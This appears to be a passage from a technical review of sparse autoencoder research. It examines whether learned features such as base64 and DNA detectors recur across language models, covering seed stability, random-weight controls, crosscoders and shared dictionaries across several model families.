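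| Training tokens | SAE with a sparsity penalty | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active features over a batch of tokens and not on each token separately.

The dictionaries trained on less text reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference. Even with 5 million tokens, predictive accuracy fell only slightly, although hardly any of the BatchTopK features matched those in the reference. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well and still not contain the features that longer training would give.

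Matches can also be loose. At 5 million tokens, 66.6% of BatchTopK features had the same match by direction as by encoder weights, but almost none of the pairs reached a cosine of 0.7 on both. In one weakly aligned pair from the SAEs with a sparsity penalty, a feature for the word "average" in statistical text was matched with one for mathematical formatting.

Even these figures may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched features have the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different seeds. They more likely started from the same seed and kept some of the initial feature order. With different seeds, fewer features would probably have matched.

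The kind of text matters too. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of text, including one made only from Wikipedia-based datasets, one that excluded them, and two formed by dividing the datasets at random. Across pairs of collections, 26% to 59% of features matched by direction and 22% to 61% by activation correlation.

For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Those directions depended far more on the text. For most pairs of text collections, almost none matched, and the highest match rate for any pair was 15%. The SAEs therefore capture something more stable than the overall spread of the data.

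The remaining differences should not all be attributed to the text. In the EleutherAI study, changing only the random seed left 58% of the features in a 32,768-feature dictionary unmatched. Smaller dictionaries overlapped more, but a 16,384-feature SAE trained on the same text from another seed would probably also have missed a sizeable share of the features.

The one-layer dictionaries were trained on the Pile, while Sonnet's were trained on a mixture that Anthropic chose to resemble Sonnet's training text. Even if both models represented DNA identically, a dictionary trained on text with little DNA might have no feature for it, just as Sonnet's dictionaries lack features for rarely mentioned chemical elements.

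### Predicting stability from one dictionary

Training many SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict them from a single SAE. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on the middle layer of Pythia-70m, using three seeds and the same text in the same order. They called a feature stable if it had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both other dictionaries.

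After the dictionaries had trained on a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable when up to 64 could be active at once, 56% when the limit was 128, and 3.4% when it was 256. The last figure is weak evidence about the model, because only about a fifth of the features in those dictionaries fired often enough to analyse, and 256 active features is a very loose limit for an activation of only 512 numbers.

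The researchers then measured six properties of each feature, such as how often it fires and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. Crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, was the most informative. They scored each property by the probability that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Crowding scored 0.816, firing frequency 0.610, and all six together 0.869.

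Features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought every SAE would be forced to find an isolated direction but would have some freedom in how it divided up a crowded region. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions hold important concepts that always attract many features.

The matched features were real counterparts, as Lim and colleagues showed by comparing when they fired. The median activation correlation between partners was 0.90, against at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Cosine similarity alone could not show this, since a feature in a crowded region can have a cosine above 0.7 with some partner just because many directions are nearby.

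Predictions of feature stability made from Pythia-70m worked almost as well on Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m as predictions fitted directly to those models. They also worked on GPT-2 small, scoring 0.772 against 0.823, after the researchers rescaled the six properties for that model. This shows that the same properties help predict which features are stable in models of different sizes, but the stable features themselves may differ.

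The findings of Lim and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues can both be true, even though unstable features lie in a smaller region in one account and in emptier places in the other. Crowding depends only on a feature's ten nearest neighbours, while the size of the region depends on how widely all the unstable features spread out. Features can therefore share a fairly low-dimensional region without having any close neighbours in it.

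### Are base64 and DNA detectors stable?

None of these studies centres on base64 or DNA, so the answer has to come from the general patterns, and these don't all agree.

Some evidence suggests that detectors for text such as Base64, DNA and Arabic script would be unstable. Base64 and DNA are recognisable almost entirely by their surface form, and surface-form features were the least likely to return in GPT-2. These kinds of text are also uncommon. Arabic script, which has one of the clearest features in the one-layer model, makes up 0.13% of that model's training tokens, while the average unstable feature in GPT-2 fires on 0.18% of tokens. This comparison is rough because the frequencies depend on the text and on how many features fire at once.

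However, the unstable features in GPT-2 often fire on short fragments or punctuation, whereas a DNA feature fires on many different tokens throughout a long passage, more like a feature for a kind of text. If base64 has split into several features with similar directions, each also has close neighbours, which is the best single sign of stability that Lim and colleagues found.

The most direct evidence comes from the one-layer models. Their dictionaries had a sparsity penalty and only 4,096 features, both of which favour stability. All four features that Bricken and colleagues studied closely still had strong matches when both the model's seed and the SAE's seed were changed. Base64 features were so dependable that the researchers used them to check whether training had gone wrong.

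Almost any reasonable dictionary will probably have some feature for base64 or DNA if the model represents them and the SAE's training text contains enough of them. A large TopK dictionary is much less certain to divide base64 into the same parts each time it is trained. A match of 0.5 or 0.6 between a small model's base64 feature and one in a large model would therefore be unsurprising, even if both models recognised base64 equally well.

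This would take little work to test. The EleutherAI researchers have published their SAEs, including the ones for Pythia-160M, which was trained on the Pile, the same collection that contained the one-layer models' DNA and base64 text. Someone could run the formulas for the two concepts on each of the nine dictionaries, record the best single feature and the best group of features, and see which of the two changes with the seed.

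## Could features recur only because the models read the same text?

Base64 and DNA strings look so unlike ordinary text that an SAE might find detectors for them in almost any network that passes token information forward, even an untrained one. Researchers match features by running both models on the same text, so two such detectors would fire on the same tokens and correlate strongly, and recurrence would mostly reflect the text rather than what the models learned.

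Even untrained transformers could share features because they read the same text. An untrained transformer has random weights, but it still gives each token a fixed list of numbers, the token's embedding. Every occurrence of "span" starts from the same embedding and produces similar activations, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. If a second untrained transformer also gets a "span" feature, the activations of the two features will have a correlation close to 1. This is a concern for comparisons between trained models, because most of the near-perfect matches that Wang and colleagues inspected were features for single tokens.

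### A model with shuffled weights

Bricken and colleagues tested the objection by randomly shuffling the entries within each of model A's weight matrices, which keeps the overall distribution of weights but removes the structure learned in training. They then trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's MLP activations.

Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others fired in recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX (a typesetting language) or code, but only on a seemingly arbitrary subset of the tokens. The researchers could not make much sense of these features. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

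This counts against the objection for base64, because a single-token feature covers very little base64 text. If base64 text consisted of 1,000 equally common tokens, an on/off feature in the shuffled model for just one of them would have a correlation of about √(1/1000), or 0.03, with a feature that fires on all 1,000. The correlation between the base64 features of models A and B is 0.85. Some base64 tokens also appear in other text. For example, "fr" is an abbreviation for French, so a base64 feature has to use the surrounding text to tell the two uses apart.

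The control has two weaknesses. The researchers judged the shuffled model's features by reading them, without the blind scoring they used for the trained model's features. They also don't report whether any of the shuffled model's features fired on base64 or DNA. A random attention block still mixes in some information about earlier tokens, which may be why some features picked out parts of LaTeX and code, and the same might happen with base64. Anthropic published the shuffled model's features, so anyone can check.

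### Random models can get good scores

A later study seems to point the other way. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

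- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and output weights left in place
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding at every occurrence of every token

In the control, "span" has a different embedding each time it appears, so a feature can't learn to recognise it.

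A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote explanations of 100 features sampled from each SAE. The same model then read passages with some tokens marked and used a feature's explanation to judge whether the feature fires on those tokens. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

The random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. This held across model sizes, and also when the researchers trained the SAEs for two of the models on ten times as much text.

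They suspected that the random models' features were simpler, so they also measured how widely each feature's strength is spread over different tokens, using entropy. A feature that fires only on "record" has an entropy of about zero. The paper gives the scores of two randomly sampled features per layer for Pythia-6.9B. Averaging these for layers 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16 gives:

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Explanation score | Entropy, layers 0–8 | Entropy, layers 12–16 |
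|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

These averages cover only ten features per version, but they agree with the pattern Heap and colleagues report from their larger samples. Features in later layers fire on a wider variety of tokens in the trained model but not in the random models.

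Two features show why the explanation score misses this. A layer 12 feature of the random model with trained embeddings is labelled "references to physical body parts or objects held in the hand" and scores 0.917. But three of its five example passages contain "on the other hand", so the feature fires on the token "hand". A layer 28 feature of the trained model is labelled as responding to fragments of words and scores only 0.713, although all five of its examples concern the company Procter & Gamble. An easy feature with a misleading label therefore scored higher than a more interesting feature with a bad label.

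Both studies found that random transformers yield mostly single-token features and that training adds more complex ones. They reached different conclusions about how interpretable a random model's dictionary is, largely because they measured interpretability differently. Bricken and colleagues excluded the single-token features and checked whether the rest made sense, whereas the other study's average score counts single-token features as fully interpretable. The studies also used different activations. The residual stream carries each token's embedding forward by adding to it, so single tokens are easy to recover even deep in a random network.

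In the first version of their paper, Heap and colleagues suggested that SAEs may give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the later version, they write more cautiously that high average scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations, and that their result doesn't mean SAEs fail to find them. The later interpretation fits the entropy results better.

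### Why random networks preserve structure

Heap and colleagues offer a simple argument for why randomness does so little damage. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, plus some noise:

x = Dz + noise

The columns of D are the directions, and z is a long list of strengths that are nearly all zero. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + new noise

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the strengths z the same. An SAE trained on Wx could therefore find features that fire on exactly the same inputs as before. If the text has sparse structure, a random layer can preserve it.

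A transformer also has nonlinear steps, so the researchers tested random two-layer MLPs on artificial data. The outputs looked fairly sparse even when the inputs were Gaussian noise, which suggests that a random network can also create apparent structure. They do not settle which effect explains the results for language models.

### Features that follow the vocabulary

The objection is strongest for single-token features, so it matters how common they are. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a 2026 study of 3.5 million features from five models, defines them as features that activate on one vocabulary item and its variants. They occur mostly in layer 0, and their share drops sharply with scale in dictionaries trained on the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, the feature directions change abruptly in the early layers, which the study interprets as a boundary between representing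 tokens and combining them.

This is mildly reassuring for Claude 3 Sonnet, a large model whose dictionaries were trained on a middle layer. Evidence from early layers and small models warrants more caution.

However, the type of SAE matters a lot. At comparable scale, the share of single-token features in layer 0 was about 46 times as high in the published Gemma dictionaries, which use JumpReLU, as in a set of Llama dictionaries, which use TopK. Comparing the two could suggest a large difference between Gemma and Llama that really comes from the SAEs.

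Dictionary size also affects which features are found. Bricken and colleagues found many single-token features in their smallest dictionaries, such as one that fires whenever the "P" at the start of a word is its own token. This puzzled them because the model can learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without using the MLP. In larger dictionaries, they found many features for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the output. They think the small dictionary had merged these into one.

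A single-token feature in a trained model can therefore be a coarse version of something the model learned, while in a shuffled model it may reflect only the token itself. The two would look the same in a small dictionary. Training a larger dictionary on each model could distinguish them, since only the trained model's feature should split into features for meaningful contexts.

Another option is to compare features after separating out what each token contributes on its own. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) describes SAEs that handle this contribution with a separate lookup table, leaving the features to represent the rest. In a blind comparison on layer 8 of GPT-2, these features were about as consistent as those of ordinary SAEs but noticeably more complex. None of the comparisons described so far used such SAEs to match features across models, but doing so would show how much of the similarity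 remains without the tokens' own contributions.

### The argument from effects

Bricken and colleagues' main reply to the objection is that an SAE is trained without information about how the model uses its activations. In the one-layer model, the SAE is trained on the activations of the MLP neurons, but not on the weights that turn those activations into scores for the next token. If a feature fires on DNA because DNA is unusual text, nothing in the SAE's training would make that feature raise the scores of DNA tokens.

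The tokens that the DNA feature promotes most are all strings of nucleotide letters, such as AGT and GCC. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and 100 of them are strings like these (both figures are invented). If the output weights were unrelated to the feature, the chance that its top ten tokens were all nucleotide strings would be below 10⁻²⁶, so the pattern must come from the model's training.

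Logit weights can still exaggerate how much the model uses a feature. The weights may be too small to matter, or the feature may fire only where other features have already made the tokens it promotes very unlikely. The weights also approximate a rescaling step before the output as linear. The researchers therefore also switched features off. Switching off the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens.

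This answers the claim that the features are only in the text. It doesn't answer the weaker objection that models A and B learned the same features because they trained on the same text. Both models learned from the Pile that Arabic tokens follow Arabic tokens, for example. Only a comparison of models trained on different text can show how much of the similarity comes from shared text. The base64 neuron in the SoLU model is the closest case, but only its label matches that of a dictionary feature.

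The logit-weight argument is also strongest in a one-layer model, because no later layers transform the feature. Bricken and colleagues say that a stronger activation should still have a larger effect in a deeper model, but that they have only heuristic arguments for this unless the activation is very small.

Reading logit weights directly from a deeper layer can also be misleading. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used the logit lens, which multiplies feature directions by the output weights. For 89% of single-token features, the most promoted token was the one on which the feature fires most strongly, compared with 12% of the features classed as polysemantic. But GPT-2, one of the models in the study, uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. A direction that merely copies a token's embedding will therefore tend to promote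 that token, even if the layers in between do nothing useful with it. In such a model, this result is weak evidence that training produced the feature.

For larger models, the argument therefore depends on interventions. Intervening on Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge and code error features changes its output in the expected ways, but nobody has paired them with features from the one-layer model and intervened on both.

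### A feature made by the tokenizer

One of model A's three base64 features fires mainly on single digits, and its existence depends on how the tokenizer splits text. The tokenizer encodes "89" in a base64 string as one token, never as "8" followed by "9". The model can therefore infer from a single-digit token that the next character isn't a digit. The digit feature promotes nearly the same tokens as the main base64 feature but gives much lower scores to digits.

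The advantage is small. In random base64, 10 of the 64 possible characters are digits, so ruling them out raises the probability of each remaining character from 1/64 to 1/54. This lowers the prediction loss by ln(64/54), or about 0.17, on each such token.

This feature passes the test of effects because the model learned to use the clue. But a tokenizer that always splits numbers into single digits would remove the clue, and the feature would be useless to a model with that tokenizer. If a large model lacks the feature, the reason might be its tokenizer rather than its size.

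The script features depend on the tokenizer too. Many Arabic characters take up two tokens in the one-layer model. The main Arabic feature typically fires only on the second token, while another feature fires on the first. If the tokenizer gave each Arabic letter its own token, there would be no reason for this split.

### Controls for a claim of recurrence

Before claiming that a feature recurs, a researcher should check that it has a closer match in the trained large model than in an untrained model of the same size. They would randomise the larger model's weights, train the same kind of dictionary on it with the same text, and search for the best match again. If the small model's base64 feature had a match of 0.6 in the trained large model and 0.55 in the random one, the 0.6 would be very weak evidence that the feature recurs. The evidence would be much stronger if the match in the random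 model were only 0.1.

Heap and colleagues found that random weights redrawn with the trained model's mean and variance gave results closer to the trained model's than its original starting weights did, so redrawn weights make a stricter test. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the other weights shows how much of a match comes from the embeddings alone. Lan and colleagues ran a control close to this one, using a partly random Pythia.

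To test whether matched features affect predictions in the same way, a researcher would switch them off in both trained models on the same text and check whether the same predictions got worse. Switching off other features that fire as often and as strongly would show how much damage any such change does. A random model can't help with this test, because its predictions are already poor.

Single-token features should have their own row in the results so that they can't raise the average for the other features. At least one comparison should use models with different training text and tokenizers, and should match features over stretches of text instead of tokens.

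These controls are practical to run on open models. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on a single GPU for each version of Pythia-6.9B and about one hour for each version of Pythia-70M.

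## Can one set of features serve several models?

When researchers match separately trained dictionaries, they can't easily tell differences between the models from differences between the SAEs. Some avoid this by training a single dictionary on several models. Each feature then has a strength and a direction in every model, so no matching is needed. But this training rewards agreement between the models, so finding agreement is much less surprising than it was for the base64 features of models A and B.

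### Crosscoders

The best-known dictionary of this kind is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They designed it mainly for finding features that persist across the layers of one model, but the same equations work for two models, A and B, that read the same text:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢᴬ · xᴬ + wᵢᴮ · xᴮ + cᵢ)

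x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ

x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

Here xᴬ and xᴮ are the two models' activations. Each feature has one strength fᵢ, computed from both activations together, and a separate direction for each model, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ. These directions can have different numbers of entries and point anywhere, so the models can differ in width and don't need a common coordinate system. A crosscoder matches features across the two models by the text they fire on.

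The loss adds up the two reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the sum of the lengths of its two directions. Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly because it is better at uncovering features that belong to one layer or one model. They could instead have used the length of the two directions joined into one long list, √(‖dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖dᵢᴮ‖²). That version favors shared features, because the penalty per unit of strength is 1.41λ for one feature whose directions both have length 1, but 2λ for two separate features, one for each model. With the sum, the penalty is 2λ in both cases.

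### Telling shared features from exclusive ones

The usual test compares the lengths of a feature's two directions, a ratio called the relative decoder norm:

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

A value near 1 means that the feature contributes almost nothing to reconstructing model B's activations, so researchers class it as exclusive to A. They class it as exclusive to B if the value is near 0 and as shared if the value is near 0.5.

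The sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. As in an ordinary SAE, the penalty reduces a feature's contribution to an activation by λ/2, to a minimum of zero. Suppose λ is 1, and base64 text adds 3 units to A's activations along one direction and 0.4 units to B's along another. The best crosscoder feature contributes 2.5 units to A and nothing to B. R is then 1, so base64 looks exclusive to A even though B also represents it, though more weakly.

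The same can happen when both models represent the concept strongly. A single shared feature and a pair of exclusive ones reconstruct the activations equally well and incur the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared one. The crosscoder might learn one base64 feature for A and another for B, and a researcher who looked only at R would wrongly report two differences between the models. A TopK rule reduces this problem, because the pair would use two of the k active features and the shared feature only one.

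Other pressures favor shared features. A dictionary has a limited number of features, and a shared feature reduces reconstruction error for both models, while an exclusive one reduces it for only one. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an informal research update from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that exclusive features tend to be polysemantic and to fire on many tokens. A plausible reason is that an exclusive feature has to be useful very often to be included in the dictionary. If so, a crosscoder will tend to miss narrow features that only one model has, and the fraction of its features that are shared will be a poor estimate of how much the models have in common.

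### Two models with different architectures

Researchers first used crosscoders to compare a model with a further-trained version of itself. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, extended this to models from different families. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. For each comparison, they aligned the text that the two tokenizers had split differently, then trained crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers.

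In their modified design, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, the researcher decides before training which features belong to A, which to B and which to both. An exclusive feature has no direction in the other model. In the version they studied most closely for Llama and Qwen, they set aside 5% of the features as exclusive. They chose this percentage in advance, so it can't be used as an estimate of how different the two models are.

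To check whether the exclusive features were exclusive, they used a test that doesn't involve the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction. They then amplified the feature in its own model and the translated version in the other, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a feature with the same effect in both models scores 1.

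The features classed as exclusive in the standard crosscoder were the 500 with the most extreme values of R for each model, after a filter for quality. Many of them scored 1, meaning that a simple linear map could still carry them over to the other model. The 500 for Llama had an average R of only 0.89, so Llama's direction was about eight times as long as Qwen's, but Qwen's had not disappeared. The dedicated design had more features that scored 5. However, a score of 5 is weaker evidence than a score of 1, because a map trained to minimise the average error may translate rare features badly even when the other model has them.

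The Qwen features included one for alignment with the views of the Chinese Communist Party, and the Llama features included one for American exceptionalism. These are plausible differences between a Chinese and an American model. But the method was designed to find differences, and the evidence about what the models share comes from another experiment.

In that experiment, they took a direction in Llama that makes it sycophantic when added to its activations. They had found it without using the crosscoder, and none of the crosscoder's 131,072 Llama directions had a cosine above 0.38 with it. To translate it for Qwen, they picked the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it and averaged their Qwen directions, weighting each by its cosine:

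vᴮ ∝ Σᵢ cos(vᴬ, dᵢᴬ) dᵢᴮ

Adding the resulting vector to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. This is good evidence that the paired directions have similar effects in the two models, since the crosscoder's training did not involve steering. But the experiment covered only three personality traits, and it tested a mixture of many features, so it doesn't show that any single feature has the same effect in both models.

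### SharedSAE, step by step

A crosscoder computes each strength from both models' activations, which is inconvenient for anyone who wants to study one model at a time. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, built a dictionary that four models share but that each can use alone. The models are Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from four developers and use four different tokenizers. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 fire at a time. Each model has its own encoder, which computes strengths, and its own set of directions. Training works as follows:

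1. All four models read the same text. An algorithm cuts it into windows, each the shortest stretch that ends at a token boundary for every model, and keeps each model's activation at the last token of the window.
2. Each encoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary.
3. Each model votes for features. Its vote is its list of strengths divided by the length of that list, so that every model has the same influence.
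4. The votes are added up, and the 128 features with the highest totals fire in all four models. Each model keeps its own strengths for them.
5. Each model's strengths have to reconstruct its own activation, and also the activations of the other three through their directions, after a rescaling that allows for the models' different magnitudes.
6. On half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model picks the 128 features for everyone.

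Step 3 divides by length so that models with large activations don't dominate the choice of features. Typical activations in these four models differ in size by up to a factor of about a thousand. Suppose only one of three features may fire, and their strengths are (300, 400, 0) in one model and (4, 0, 3) in another. Adding these gives (304, 400, 3), so the middle feature is chosen even though its strength in the second model is zero. Dividing each list by its length (500 and 5) gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), which add up to (1.4, 0.8, 0.6), so the first feature, which is active in both models, is chosen. In a test without this step, Gemma contributed 93% of the total used to choose features.

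Step 6 prepares the dictionary for use with one model. In a shorter training run without this step, Gemma's reconstruction score using its own feature selection was 0.155, compared with 0.727 with the step.

The alignment in step 1 failed for only nine of about 11,500 passages, and 93% of the windows are a single token long in every model. Seven of the failures were in non-Latin scripts, including a Hebrew word with vowel marks, and the other two were long strings of digits. The failures are too rare to affect the averages, but they occur in the kinds of text that several of the one-layer model's best-known features activate on.

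### What the shared dictionary kept

The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in each model's activations when features were selected separately for each model. Four SAEs, each dedicated to one model, explained 83.1%, so the shared dictionary retained 96.6% of their explained variance. Substituting its approximations into the models worsened their predictions only slightly more than substituting those of the dedicated SAEs.

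The comparison with matching features from separately trained SAEs is more relevant to recurrence. Ognev and colleagues took each feature in one model's dedicated SAE and found its best match in another model's, which gave a median activation correlation of 0.428. For the shared dictionary, the median correlation between the same feature in two models was 0.785, about 1.8 times as high.

They also trained two earlier kinds of shared dictionary, developed by other researchers for image models and for combinations of images and text. For each batch, USAE encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model and reconstructs every model's activations from the result. SPARC is more like SharedSAE, in that it selects features jointly and reconstructs activations across models. But it first scales every activation to the same length, which discards information about magnitude, and it never selects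 features from one model alone during training.

| Dictionary | Variance explained, each model choosing alone | Median correlation, joint choice | Median correlation, each model choosing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.831 | – | 0.428 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| USAE | 0.760 | – | 0.000 |

The correlations for SPARC and USAE come from versions with less training than those in the variance column. Ognev and colleagues also wrote their own version of USAE because its developers had released no code. These two rows may therefore be somewhat unfair to the older methods.

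### Why each model has to choose alone

SPARC has the highest correlation in the table when it selects features jointly for all the models, and a correlation of zero when it selects them separately for each model. Joint selection forces each feature to be on or off for all the models at once, and this alone produces a high correlation.

Suppose a feature fires rarely, and a joint rule decides on which tokens. On those tokens its strength averages 1 in each of two models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two models' strengths are otherwise completely unrelated. The correlation between them is still about

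1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8

because both strengths are zero on nearly every token and well above zero on the same few. A correlation of 0.8 under a joint choice can therefore mean only that the two models were given the same switch. When each model chooses its own features, they have to agree on when the feature fires as well as how strongly.

The models agree on some features even though SPARC's median is zero. On a typical token, 49 of the 128 features each model chose were the same for all four, not far below SharedSAE's 59. But Gemma used only about 7,700 different features, while OLMo used about 31,000. The models agree well on a small core of common features, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.77 in the pairs that include Gemma. In the other pairs, most features are rare ones outside this core, and the models don't agree on them, so the median is zero. A median over features gives equal weight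 to a feature that fires 50 times and one that fires 50,000 times, so it can differ a lot from the agreement on an average token.

### How much of the agreement did training impose?

SharedSAE's 0.785 is also a product of its training, because step 5 directly rewards each feature for carrying the same information in every model. When Ognev and colleagues removed that reward in a shorter run, the median correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698, and the number of a feature's 50 strongest examples shared by all four models fell from 20 to 10. Some of the remaining agreement also comes from the training setup, because features were still selected jointly across the models.

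An encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of one model's activation, so training could not make a base64 feature fire for Gemma if nothing in Gemma's activations distinguished base64 from other text. The shared dictionary therefore shows that all four models contain the information its features depend on, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A shared dictionary doesn't show that separate SAEs would have found the same features in each model. In the earlier example, a dictionary can represent New York City with one feature or with a combination of two broader ones. Separate SAEs might represent the city differently in different models, whereas a shared dictionary uses one description for all of them. This makes the models look more alike than separate SAEs would suggest, and it is hard to say which result is more accurate. If the two descriptions hold the same information, matching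 features across separate SAEs understates the similarity. But if one of the models uses the two-part description in its later computations, the shared dictionary hides a difference.

Ognev and colleagues also matched SAEs that were trained separately, which better measures what the models share when training doesn't encourage shared features. The median best match was 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds, and 0.45 for SAEs trained on different models. That drop is more than twice as large as the one Wang and colleagues found between Pythia and Mamba. One likely reason is that Pythia and Mamba shared training text and a tokenizer, while these four models shared neither. The comparison is rough because the studies differ in many other ways, including how much text they used to train the SAEs (only about 4 million positions here). But it suggests that features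 from separately developed models match considerably less well than the earlier figures imply.

Adding a new model to a finished dictionary is a stricter test of the shared features. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and then trained only an encoder and a set of directions for the fourth, repeating this with each model left out in turn. On average, the new model's reconstruction was 97.9% as good as that of its dedicated SAE, and its features correlated with those of the original models as well as if it had been included from the start. The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces three-quarters of its attention layers with a different mechanism. Because the features were learned without the new model, this is stronger evidence that they are useful descriptions of models in general. However, the new model's encoder still learned to pick the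 features that the other models picked, so the match is partly a product of training.

The dictionary was trained on educational web pages in English, and the agreement held up fairly well on Wikipedia, where the median correlation was 0.72. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the sharing "is a property of the models, not of the shared training text". The result shows that the dictionary hasn't merely memorised patterns in one collection of text. But language models are usually trained on Wikipedia too, so the result can't show that models trained on different text would learn the same features.

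Single-token features don't account for most of the agreement either, because they made up only 1.3% to 1.7% of the features, depending on the model.

### Do shared features do the same thing?

Ognev and colleagues selected 90 features, partly for their high correlations across the four models. For each feature, they wrote one description per model, based on that model's strongest examples. The four descriptions named the same concept for 88 of the 90 features. The rate for the whole dictionary is probably lower, because the selection favored features that agreed well.

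The matched features agreed less in their effects than in their firing, so similar firing again doesn't reliably mean similar effects. The researchers amplified a feature in each model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19 for matched features and zero for mismatched ones. This somewhat underestimates the similarity, since one geology feature promoted English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. In a steering test of 12 features, those for topics such as geology and religion changed what the models wrote about, but those that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, never did at any strength.

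They also searched the dictionary for 13 kinds of feature described in earlier studies, including studies of the one-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. For each kind, they wrote eight pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without. A feature passed only if it responded in all four models and its strongest examples in new text also showed the concept. Most candidates failed, often because the feature followed the topic of the test texts. The few that passed include features for praise, negative emotion and expressions of uncertainty such as "perhaps". The failures don't show that the models lack the other features, because the dictionary was small and its training text narrow. But this search is close to the test that the claim about recurrence needs, and its result was mixed even though the training favored agreement between the models.

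Almost no features belonged to only one model. About 1,100 seemed to at first, but most of them also responded in other models, though too weakly to be selected. A check of the most doubtful cases left 24 exclusive features, or 0.07% of the dictionary, and 21 of these belonged to Gemma. Jiralerspong and Bricken, in contrast, reserved 5% of their dictionary for exclusive features and found meaningful ones. The two studies used different models, but they also used different training objectives. A dictionary trained to reconstruct every model from every other gains little from features that only one model has.

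### A shared space instead of a shared dictionary

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, align the models before training the SAE. They translate every model's activations into a common space of 3,072 dimensions and train a single ordinary SAE there. Each model has one adapter that translates its activations into the common space and another that translates them back. The adapters are linear, apart from a standard rescaling of each model's activations and two small networks that all the models share.

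Three terms in the loss shape the common space. The first penalizes any difference between an activation and the result of translating it into the space and back. The second penalizes any difference between an activation translated from one model to another and the activation the other model computes on the same text. The third, a contrastive term, pushes each text's position in the space to be closer to another model's position for the same text than to that model's positions for thousands of other texts. The researchers built the space with four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, then froze everything and attached a fifth, OLMo-2-7B, by training only its adapters.

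The SAE has 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, and it received no information about which model an activation came from. The overlap between two models on a given text is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in at least one. It averaged about 0.6 for every pair of models, so roughly 24 of the 32 active features were the same. The overlap was equally high for pairs that included OLMo, although the SAE was not trained on OLMo's activations.

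They also measured how well individual features agree across models by comparing the texts on which each feature fires most strongly. The median overlap among 590 candidate features was 0.57. If each set had 100 texts, two models would share a little over 70. This is a good result, but 590 features are less than 2% of the dictionary. The examples they show, such as features for numbers and for nationalities, also come from the group with the highest overlap.

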